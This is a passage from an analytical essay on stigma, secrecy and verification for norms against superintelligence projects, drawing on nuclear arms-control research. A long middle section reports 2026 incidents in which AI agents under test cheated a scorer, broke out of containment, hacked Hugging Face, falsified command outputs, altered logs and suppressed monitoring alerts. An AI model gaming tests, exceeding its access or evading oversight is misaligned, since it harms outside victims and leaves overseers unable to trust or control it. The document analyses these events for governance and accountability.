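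In the first experiment, secrecy lowered the initial rating by 0.60 points. Once people knew the outcome, secrecy lowered it by only 0.16, while success raised it by 1.20. Across the three experiments, the effect of success was 2.5 to 6.5 times as large as that of secrecy. In the third experiment, Myrick told participants that, according to military experts, secrecy would make no difference to the outcome. Secrecy then lowered the rating by 0.89 points before people knew the outcome and by 0.55 afterwards. People seem to object more to secrecy when it makes no difference to the outcome.

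Myrick's participants were judging their own government, and the stories mentioned no international norm against its actions. Foreigners judging a secret violation might be much harsher. At home, though, her results count against relying on the stigma of concealment that Daley's rule against undeclared training runs would create. A developer could say that it kept a run secret to protect an expensive product, and the public in its own country might forgive the secrecy if the project succeeded. That public would probably see a successful bid for superintelligence as a very large success.

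### How exposure can weaken a norm

When monitors discover a violation, it seems obvious that they should publish it. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare* (2018), argue that publicity can damage a norm in two ways:

- Pessimism: people obey a rule partly because they overestimate how many others obey it. A government that learns that many others are cheating expects less disgrace if it cheats too.
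- Threat: some violations endanger other states. A government that learns that its rival is building a nuclear weapon may want one for self-defence, whatever it thinks of the norm.

The idea behind the first mechanism comes from the sociologists Wilbert Moore and Melvin Tumin, who suggested in 1949 that knowledge of violations may damage a system of norms more than the violations themselves do. Torture abroad seldom threatens other governments, so publicity about it would act mainly through pessimism. Publicity about a rival's nuclear weapons could act through both mechanisms.

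Carnegie and Carson model their argument as a game between three states. State A may secretly break a rule. An enforcer finds out and decides whether to publicize the violation. State B learns only what the enforcer publicizes, then decides whether to break the rule too.

Suppose B values each state that obeys the rule, including itself, at 3 points. B gains 2 points at home from breaking the rule, and another 4 in security if A has broken it too.

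- If B knows that A obeys, B gets 6 points from obeying and 5 from breaking the rule, so it obeys.
- If B knows that A has broken the rule, B gets 3 points from obeying and 6 from breaking it, so it breaks it.
- If B hears nothing, it obeys as long as it thinks the chance that A is cheating is below 25 percent.

The enforcer therefore does best to publicize the violation, unless A would persist despite the publicity and B would copy A on finding out, in which case it does best to hide it.

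The enforcer's freedom to hide violations can also lead B to break the rule, because B knows that silence may conceal a violation. Suppose 30 percent of states in A's position cheat, and the enforcer can stop half of the cheaters by exposing them and hides the rest. When B hears nothing, it thinks there is an 18 percent chance that A is cheating, and it obeys. If the enforcer can stop only a fifth of the cheaters, that chance rises to 26 percent and B breaks the rule, even though A is usually innocent. If the enforcer had to publish everything, its silence would reassure B completely, but B would break the rule whenever the enforcer exposed a cheater and failed to stop it. Carnegie and Carson suggest that fear of hidden violations may partly explain why the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, gained more power after 1990.

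The game supports the threat mechanism much better than the pessimism mechanism. Carnegie and Carson assume that a state's willingness to obey doesn't depend on how many others disobey, so B copies A only because A's violation makes weapons more useful to B. The argument that publicity reduces disgrace therefore has to rest on the sociology and historical evidence.

### Thirteen secret nuclear programmes

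For historical evidence, Carnegie and Carson studied secret nuclear weapons programmes pursued after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took shape in the late 1960s. They used declassified American documents to judge whether officials expected each programme to stop under pressure and whether they expected other states to respond with their own. They then checked whether the United States shared what it knew, openly or through confidential talks and authorised leaks.

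| | Low risk that others would follow | High risk that others would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Violator likely to give up | Published: Algeria, Libya | Published: North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq after 1990 |
| Violator unlikely to give up | Published: Brazil, Argentina | Hidden: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

American officials had concluded by 1969 that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that no pressure would make it disarm. They feared that Egypt and Syria would seek Soviet nuclear protection, and that more distant states would be less willing to sign the treaty. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". When the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, visited Washington that September, the two governments agreed to keep Israel's weapons secret. Carter's silence after the Vela flash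 ten years later fits the same pattern.

South Korea was a close ally too, but it depended on US loans, military aid and protection, so American officials expected it to give in. In 1975 they consulted its potential nuclear suppliers and told reporters about the programme. South Korea had suspended it by the end of 1976. Brazil was unlikely to give in, but Argentina, the neighbour with most reason to worry, was already holding talks with it. Washington publicised Brazil's programme, and American pressure annoyed both countries so much that they began to cooperate on nuclear matters.

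All 13 cases fit the theory, but the researchers classified the cases themselves, as Vaynman and Volpe did. Carnegie and Carson concede that Pakistan's programme might also have stayed secret for other reasons. India is an awkward case because it announced its 1974 explosion itself, and Washington could only play it down. The most obvious rival explanation is that the United States protected its friends. That doesn't explain Iraq or India, which were not allies, or the exposure of South Korea, but it may well have contributed to the decision about Israel.

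A more serious limitation is that the documents mostly show what officials believed publicity would do, not whether they were right. In July 1970 *The New York Times* reported that American officials assumed Israel had a bomb or its parts and worried about the effect on India, Japan and Sweden. Of those three, only India went on to explode a nuclear device, and it had refused to join the treaty before the article appeared. Kissinger could have said that the article had little effect because Washington never confirmed it, but publicity may also have been less dangerous than he feared.

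Even on Carnegie and Carson's account, publicizing violations usually helps. It can stop a violator that depends on others, and it reassures states that they would hear about cheating. It does little harm to a well-established norm, because one violation among many obedient states doesn't suggest cheating is normal. It also makes little difference if everyone already assumes cheating is common. Publicity is most dangerous when the norm is young, the violator won't stop, and its rivals are likely to copy it.

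A norm against bids for superintelligence would be young, and a rival's bid would be extremely threatening, so exposing one bid could prompt several more. It therefore matters whether monitors report violations publicly or in confidence. But a training run still under way is easier to stop than a finished weapon, so early exposure might work as it did in South Korea, especially if the developer depends on foreign chips.

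The enforcer also has to want the norm to survive. Carnegie and Carson (2019) point out in *Reckless Rhetoric?* that earlier research focused on leaders who respond to violations by trying to protect international rules, and argue that leaders such as Donald Trump are different. An accuser that wants to be free of a rule, as Washington may have wanted to be when it accused China of a secret test, can use publicity to persuade others that nobody is keeping it.

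### What each condition is needed for

The original thesis treats stigma as one thing. It becomes more defensible once it distinguishes between forming a stigma, applying it to a violator and keeping it alive after a violation:

| | Observability | Attribution | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a stigma | People need to know what kind of act it is and what harm it does, but need not have caught anyone | Not needed | People have to see the harm as something an actor could choose to cause |
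| Applying it to a violator | Needed, at least as a widely shared belief | Needed | Not strictly needed, but increases the blame |
| Keeping it alive after a violation | Helps if the violator gives in or others condemn it, and can hurt if cheating seems common or threatening | Helps to confine the blame to one violator | An apparent accident probably does less damage than a deliberate violation |

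Observability and attribution are therefore preconditions only for disgracing a particular violator, and intent is not a precondition even there.

After a violation, whether other governments condemn, excuse or copy it matters more than how much they know about it. The norm against bombing cities failed because governments copied a violation that everyone had seen, whereas the norm against biological weapons survived a large violation that few people could prove. The violator's response matters too. Syria denied using chemical weapons, so it at least did not challenge the rule against them in principle.

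Monitoring training runs would mostly help with the second row of the table. For a stigma against superintelligence to form, people would probably need to see AI systems cause harm that they could imagine on a much larger scale, just as people who knew about epidemics could imagine a biological attack.

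## How blame was assigned when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026

In 2026 AI systems did some visible harm. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running programs or searching the web. In June an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents from tests of their own models.

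These incidents are a useful test of the three conditions, even though none was a bid for superintelligence, because people already agree that breaking into someone else's computers is wrong. The lack of an established norm explains why Hiroshima brought so little disgrace, but it can't explain a mild reaction to these break-ins. This section focuses mostly on the attack on Hugging Face because it is the best documented.

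### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents had driven the whole attack. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company had not determined which model the agents ran on. The public did not learn who was responsible until five days later.

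OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible, either. According to its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later its monitoring picked up odd activity on its own research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they got in touch, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026).

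By then the behaviour behind the attack was more than two months old:

| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew | What OpenAI blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left each other messages and reached the internet during training | From May | One team noticed in late May | August, from OpenAI | Impossible tasks, and habits carried over from training agents to work in teams |
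| Took over a software server inside OpenAI | 26 June to 5 July | First alert on 27 June, takeover found on 5 July | August, from OpenAI | An unknown flaw in a supplier's software |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | The attack on 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July, from OpenAI | Agents cheating on a test, and safeguards too weak to stop them |

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack, whereas OpenAI dates its investigation from its own alert on 19 July. Each account is partly right. The alert showed OpenAI that agents were loose on its own systems, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI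 discovered its responsibility for the Hugging Face attack when it asked for the credentials to be cancelled. The difference affects how much blame OpenAI gets, because a company looks more careful if it catches its own mistake than if it hears of it from the victim.

### Attribution from the developer's own records

Hugging Face would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI without help, because it had the name of the server. But the name didn't show who or what was controlling the server, since an OpenAI employee or a criminal who had taken over the company's machines would have left the same trace. The evidence that models were acting without instructions is in the transcripts of each agent's actions and written reasoning, and only OpenAI had the full set.

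OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read some of the agents' transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and did not pay them. It redacted parts of their report, but they say they noted wherever this removed something important to their conclusions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to study only 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt's summary (2026) lists other matters that the agreement excluded, including how well the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI investigated.

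These limits matter for blame because that week's transcripts are good evidence of what the agents did, but most of the evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand comes from May, June and the first days of July. The public has that earlier evidence mainly from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations with deeper access to trace such behaviour to its root causes.

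The records may also be unreliable, because the agents tried to falsify them. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents deliberately produced false outputs to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators saw agents only testing this trick, and the tests were all easy to notice. The agents also altered some logs, but the investigators found no successful change to the transcripts themselves. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The company's own files are nearly the only evidence, and both the company and its agents had an interest in what those files contained.

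Outsiders know even less about other incidents. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control by the time of the lawsuit but had admitted more than 80 to investigators. No court has tested the allegation, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

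Contractors can make attribution even harder. Some incidents involved Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, or the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, notes that OpenAI later described these incidents as separate from the Hugging Face attack. When a contractor runs the test, the developer can blame a badly sealed test environment, and the contractor can blame the model for behaving worse than the developer had led it to expect. An investigator would need both companies' records to decide which explanation is right. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI built the model and ran the test itself, so it could not blame a contractor.

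### What the agents were after

No person ordered the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI called the agents' actions unintended, and *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. California doesn't accuse OpenAI of wanting the attack.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. METR and Redwood found that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any task in the test. About 1,200 agents, which should have worked separately, used an improvised message board to help each other, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic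 scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted answers to particular tasks or access that the group could share.

The attack could not have helped. The agents had read a published description of the test and inferred that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI also found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among 198, of the test's 898, that none of its models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it looked impossible.

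Some of the agents' written reasoning contained doubts. One agent noted that the attack on Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, and weighed this against its goal of finding a solution. In a person, this would be good evidence of knowing wrongdoing. But critics did not accept that blaming the agents could excuse the company. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

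### An accident, or a risk OpenAI chose to run

OpenAI has a reasonable case that the attack was an accident. It had isolated the test from the internet, and the agents got out through a flaw nobody had known about. After the agents took over its server in early July, OpenAI took the server offline, revoked their access, tightened its controls and warned the supplier. The agents then found a different way out.

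The case that OpenAI was reckless rests on what happened before the attack. One team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet in late May. When an alert sounded on 27 June, investigators linked it to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of a server. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face's systems began four days later. OpenAI also had an automatic review, used to protect its customers, that would probably have raised the alarm. It flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later ran it on a sample of the transcripts.

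OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This is Thompson's problem of many hands inside a single company, since the people who knew about the message board were not the people who decided to resume the tests. But staff who had known about it for more than a week could have told their leaders. The published record fairly strongly supports a finding of negligence. Recklessness would require that someone with the power to stop the tests understood the risk. The staff on call in June may come close to meeting that standard, but outsiders would need to know what they understood at the time.

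California goes further than either. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and attributes it to a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, not that it knowingly attacked Hugging Face. This is closest to an accusation of recklessness as company policy. Among security specialists, IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives a narrower account, citing gaps in monitoring and governance.

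OpenAI says it switched off the safeguards because it has to know what a model can do before it can decide which protections the public version needs. California replies that the company deliberately removed protections from models it knew to be unpredictable. OpenAI's explanation justifies testing without safeguards, but not in an environment that agents had already escaped.

Surprise became a weaker excuse for the escape as the year went on, as it had for nuclear weapons safety tests that kept producing nuclear yields. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had announced tighter security, another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until people intervened.

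Bonta's suit asks a court to make OpenAI test and develop its models safely, not to stop developing them. California also has a large financial stake in the industry. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. It also mentions industry insiders who consider AI a threat to human society. They object to AI development itself, but California based its case on safeguards, monitoring and misleading assurances.

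### Disgrace or regulatory trouble

In August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI about any unauthorised access by its agents during July. Other state attorneys general said they were investigating too, and California filed the first state lawsuit over the attacks. OpenAI also faced a Senate inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission was looking into the industry, and Australia held a hearing. Members of Congress proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits.

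OpenAI also slowed its own work in a race that it wanted to win. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack. It delayed its largest training runs, paused training of its most capable models in September, and later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These steps are poor evidence of stigma, though, because a company that could not keep its agents contained would take the same steps for purely technical reasons.

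Most of this was ordinary regulatory trouble. California brought a civil case under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, seeking 2,500 dollars from each of two defendants for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total 400,000 dollars, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, and California also wants the company to give up profits from the challenged practices. Either way, these are financial penalties that OpenAI can pay and move on from.

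There is little sign that others shunned OpenAI, as they might a disgraced company. Hugging Face, the victim, cleared it of malice and was named with it in the headline of the first announcement, and in September OpenAI joined a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. According to Hugging Face, the intruders reached five customer datasets, apparently connected with the tests, and did not affect its other customer-facing services. On this evidence, the harm was modest and OpenAI had neither wanted nor clearly expected the attack, so mild public blame is about what Cushman's findings would predict.

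Bonta's criticism of the company's culture is the nearest thing to stigma, because it condemns what kind of company OpenAI is as well as what it did. Unlike Syria, which denied using sarin, OpenAI did not deny the hack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that a spokesman complained in its defence that the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge every major laboratory had identified. This may well be true, but it is also what Carnegie and Carson's first mechanism would lead one to fear, since each further disclosure from Anthropic, Meta or Google made an escaped agent look more like a normal hazard of the industry and less like a reason to shun one company.

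### What disclosure cost

OpenAI's disclosures did hurt the company. Bonta's complaint cites the October report about suppressed alerts and OpenAI's finding, published a month later, that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that had never looked for these problems, or had kept its findings private, would have given him less to cite.

But California also sued over information it believes OpenAI withheld. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes the allegation that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld the full list of incidents. The lawsuit therefore gives developers reasons both to publish less and to publish more.

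Whether a company has more reason to disclose an incident or hide it depends on how likely the secret is to come out. Suppose a company loses one unit of reputation if it admits an incident and three if it hides the incident and somebody finds out (both figures are invented). Hiding is then the better choice for its reputation whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three. For the Hugging Face attack, discovery was almost certain, because the victim had already published its account and had the name of OpenAI's server. For an agent that never left OpenAI's own network, the chance may have been very small. The 27 disclosures out of more than 80 are consistent with that incentive, but also with a company leaving out trivial cases.

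Since 16 September, OpenAI's stated policy has been to disclose such incidents even when it is unsure how much they matter. Subpoenas make this policy more attractive because they raise the chance that a hidden incident will come out. But they can't reveal incidents that a company never recorded, so a competitor with weaker monitoring would have fewer incidents to disclose and a better reputation than it deserved. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta's office was also examining Anthropic, so OpenAI may not remain the only company that has to answer for what its agents did.

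## What transparency would have to show, and to whom

OpenAI's experience suggests that voluntary disclosure does most harm to the companies that look hardest for problems, so a norm against bids for superintelligence would need records that developers can't opt out of keeping. Those records would also have to convince people outside the industry. A cryptographic proof of what a chip computed might convince a foreign engineer but mean nothing to a voter or to the foreign ministry of a country without AI companies.

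Most of the measures that researchers have proposed help with observability:

| Measure | Condition it helps to meet | What it would establish | Who would know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs above a threshold | Observability | That a large run is planned or under way | The authority that receives the declarations |
| Chip inventories | Observability | How much computing each owner could do | Inspectors |
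| Tamper-evident logs | Observability and attribution | What the chips did, and for which customer | The developer or cloud host |
| Attestation by the chips themselves | Observability | Where a chip is, or which program it ran | Inspectors |
| Inspections for hidden clusters | Observability | Whether a suspicious building contains AI chips | Inspectors |
| Chain of custody for chips | Attribution | Who last answered for the chips in an undeclared cluster | Whoever keeps the register |
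| Whistleblowers | Attribution and intent | Who gave the order, and what they knew | Whoever receives the report |
| A body with a mandate to name violators | Attribution | A finding that third parties can accept | The body, then its member states |
| A duty to declare in advance | Intent | That a developer who stayed silent was hiding the run | Whoever finds the run |

Declaration has two rows because it does two jobs. It tells the authority about lawful runs, and it makes an undeclared run look deliberate.

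### Accounting for chip time

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the uses of compute that developers declare and making sure that there are no others. For declared uses, inspectors check that a model came from the training run the developer describes, then test whether the model, data and code have the properties the rule requires. To rule out undeclared uses, they account for all the computing at known data centres and look for unknown data centres or scattered collections of chips. The scheme covers only uses of compute that involve thousands of chips running for months, so it does not apply to small users.

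*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains how the accounting could work. A data centre keeps a register of how its chips have been used. Inspectors check the register, for instance by re-running part of a declared job on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. They only have to show that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden run, so they don't have to identify every job.

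How much they have to explain depends on the limit. Take a site with 100,000 H100 chips, each doing 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP of useful work per second, as in the earlier example, and suppose inspectors can explain 95 percent of the chip time. The remainder is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which would reach 10^26 FLOP in:

10^26 / (5,000 × 3.5 × 10^14) ≈ 57 million seconds ≈ 22 months

That would be a comfortable margin, but under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same 5 percent would be enough for a violation in less than a week. To restore the 22-month margin, inspectors would have to account for all but 50 of the 100,000 chips. A lower limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but it leaves far more room for cheating within the inspectors' margin of error.

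### Six layers, and how many exist

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six ways of gathering the evidence. They call these ways layers because each, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself and so back up the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity, which inspectors analyse without seeing the developer's secrets | A state may not trust whoever made the chips, and insecure chips may need replacing |
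| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips, and software compares it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total computing, while trusted computers re-run samples of declared work | Developers might write code that fools a partial re-run |
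| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a confidential channel | It depends on how many people are in the plot and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking | Third parties can't easily check the results |

The three that rely on people could start with little preparation. The three that rely on devices can probably be circumvented until engineers solve a long list of problems, including how to build tamper-proof server casings and small computing clusters that rival states can both guard.

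Scher and Thiergart similarly judge that the great majority of a wider range of mechanisms need years of research. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count chips and install cameras to make sure that no chip leaves. A less intrusive method would locate each chip by how quickly it answers servers around the world. But the chip would have to identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

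Scher and Thiergart also favor a simpler measure, a cap on how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections would be enough to answer users' questions in text, but they would cripple a training run that needs thousands of chips to share updates constantly. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but not to any code. A secure processor attached to each chip could do more, such as saving snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

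A ban defined by what a system can do would also need proof that the model being tested is the one the developer trained or uses. Some existing chips can run software in a sealed environment, where both sides approve the code and neither sees the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would withstand attack by a well-resourced state. Tests of what a model can do are also immature, so inspectors could examine the right model and still misjudge it.

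Governments can make up for missing technology by allowing more physical access. In principle, they could reach an agreement before better chips are available, but they would have to accept inspectors inside their most sensitive buildings.

The personnel layers may back each other up less than their number suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence each have a 40 percent chance of exposing a secret run. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 percent. But a programme that picks loyal staff, pays them well and watches them closely weakens all three at once, and the combined chance could fall towards 40 percent. Intelligence is weakened least, because intercepts don't depend on staff choosing to speak up.

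### Chips that nobody is tracking

Inspectors could start with the factories that make high-end AI chips, because there are few of them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored building. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production at these few sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

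Tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Koopmanschap and Barten add that tracking new chips works at any compute limit, because inspectors register every chip individually. Hidden clusters become harder to find as the limit falls, but if all new chips are registered, the search has to succeed only once, at the start of the agreement. The roughly one million chips that analysts would be unable to trace are therefore most dangerous when a treaty is new.

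*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that governments could not simply ignore old chips until new ones outnumbered them, because the risk comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. It also argues that governments could not rely on owners to volunteer their chips, since the US and Chinese governments would each assume the other was holding some back.

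Custody records would also help with attribution. If inspectors found 5,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse, the serial numbers would lead to the company that last signed for them, which would then have to explain a sale, a theft or a loan. This is weaker evidence than the flight records that identified Syrian squadrons, because thieves and smugglers can move chips and cloud customers can use them remotely. Still, a company would have a defence if it had promptly reported a theft, but not if it had reported nothing. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations, and five include protection for whistleblowers.

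### Who may accuse

All this evidence would go first to inspectors, companies and governments. For stigma, somebody has to turn it into an accusation that others accept.

Daley imagines a technical secretariat that the United States and China would govern jointly. It would compare companies' tamper-evident records with chip inventories and ask for access when the two didn't match. The MIRI draft would give overall control to an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, and would support each country's own efforts to check on the other.

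The two governments most likely to be accused would run the organisation that does the accusing. Russia's veto ended one such investigation in Syria, and a two-member council that had to agree on every finding would never name either of its members. If each member could accuse the other alone, other countries would have only one rival's word against the other's, as they did after the American charge about Lop Nur. A secretariat that could publish technical findings without a vote would avoid both problems, and states could still vote on the punishment. But neither superpower has an obvious reason to want one.

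Publishing immediately could also prompt rivals to start their own projects. As a compromise, the secretariat could notify the violator privately and publish if the run had not stopped within a fixed number of days. The deadline would have to be short. Daley points out that finding a forbidden run after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning, so he wants monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenges. A fixed deadline has another advantage over letting the secretariat choose when to publish, because other states would know that silence beyond the deadline meant it had found nothing.

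Whistleblowers can reveal who gave an order and what that person had been told, which chip records don't show. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. They probably have different kinds of violation in mind. A secret training run inside a large company involves hundreds of people who joined to build products, and some of them would object. A state programme with a few dozen vetted staff has fewer potential informants, and their government could punish them or their families. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own state, but a treaty can't do much for someone still in the country.

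They also want the reports to be narrow in scope and confidential, which protects trade secrets and the informant. But the best evidence of intent might then reach only a few officials.

### Making silence suspicious

Once developers have a duty to declare, silence is a breach. How much people blame a silent developer depends on what they infer from the silence, which depends on how reliably innocent developers declare.

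Suppose that developers carry out 200 runs above the threshold in a year and that 10 of them belong to bids for superintelligence. Six of those 10 go undeclared. If innocent developers forget or refuse to declare only 2 percent of the time, about four of the other 190 runs also go undeclared. An undeclared run then has a 61 percent chance of being a bid, compared with 5 percent for a run chosen at random. If innocent developers fail to declare 20 percent of the time, there are 38 innocent undeclared runs, and the chance falls to 14 percent. (All of these figures are invented.)

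The rule therefore needs to be easy and familiar enough that nearly every honest company follows it. Companies would probably comply more often with a form that requires a start date, a site and an approximate amount of compute than with a requirement to disclose the training method. Each missing form would then be stronger evidence against the company that failed to file it.

Refusing an inspection could work the same way. Baker and colleagues note that a state that won't cooperate with nuclear inspectors can be presumed to be cheating, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. Accusers would then have to prove only that the inspectors had asked for access, had a right to it, and were refused, not what was in the building.

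### What inspectors also learn

Some governments would refuse monitoring even if they were complying. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. It has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security, and sometimes no amount of monitoring does both. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, and many governments took this as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think Iraq was protecting its security instead. If they are right, a rule that treats refusal as guilt would have wrongly condemned Iraq for hiding weapons.

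Suppose a foreign government needs six days of access a month to trust a laboratory, but the laboratory's government will tolerate only four before it fears for its secrets, so they cannot agree. A device that reports only the total compute might reduce the need to three days, and then both sides could agree to three or four. But if better software let the visitors work out the laboratory's research schedule from the same data, the host might cut its limit to two days, and the two governments would again be unable to agree.

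*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), also by Vaynman, sorts monitoring technology by three effects:

- Unilateral monitoring: satellites already photograph military bases, so using the pictures to check a treaty gives nothing more away. Agreements that need only this kind of evidence escape the trade-off.
- Demonstrable control: a tool with a fixed resolution, or one that switches off, lets both sides settle in advance what it will collect. The side that owns the tool may have to reveal how it works before the other side believes this.
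- Concealment: technology that makes cheating easier to hide increases the access inspectors need, and with it the cost to the host.

According to the article, better monitoring may not always help, because governments may refuse tools that work too well. Soviet and American inspection teams routinely included intelligence officers, and each side quietly accepted this. Some exposure is also unavoidable, because a country that proves there are no missiles at its bases has to say where the bases are, and an enemy could use that list to choose targets.

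Daley applies this to the duty to declare training runs and finds that the problems make each other worse. Even bare totals of chip use, if inspectors collect them for long enough, may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A government that fears this releases less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then point to the doubt and demand stricter checks, which require more access and increase the original fear. Better AI speeds up the cycle because it helps inspectors both to detect violations and to infer things they are not supposed to learn.

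Daley suggests slowing this down with what he calls filterability. The equipment should separate the one fact inspectors need from everything else, and the host should be able to check what they collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that filterability works across a whole agreement against a determined state. Daley also recommends that both countries test verification methods together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban through the Group of Scientific Experts, but it took two decades, which he thinks is too long for AI.

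As in the 1963 dispute over inspections, governments would have to make a political choice about how much doubt to accept, because no test will settle how large a secret training run inspectors must catch, how quickly and how reliably. Domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also create uncertainty that makes agreements between rivals possible, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's book on arms control.

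The tools that protect secrets best leave outsiders with the least to look at, which is a further problem for stigma that neither Vaynman nor Daley dwells on. If a sealed device shows only that a data centre complied, the two governments that built it may be satisfied. Everyone else has to trust those governments, the engineers who vetted the device and the secretariat that read it. Satellite pictures are much cruder evidence, but any newspaper can buy them.

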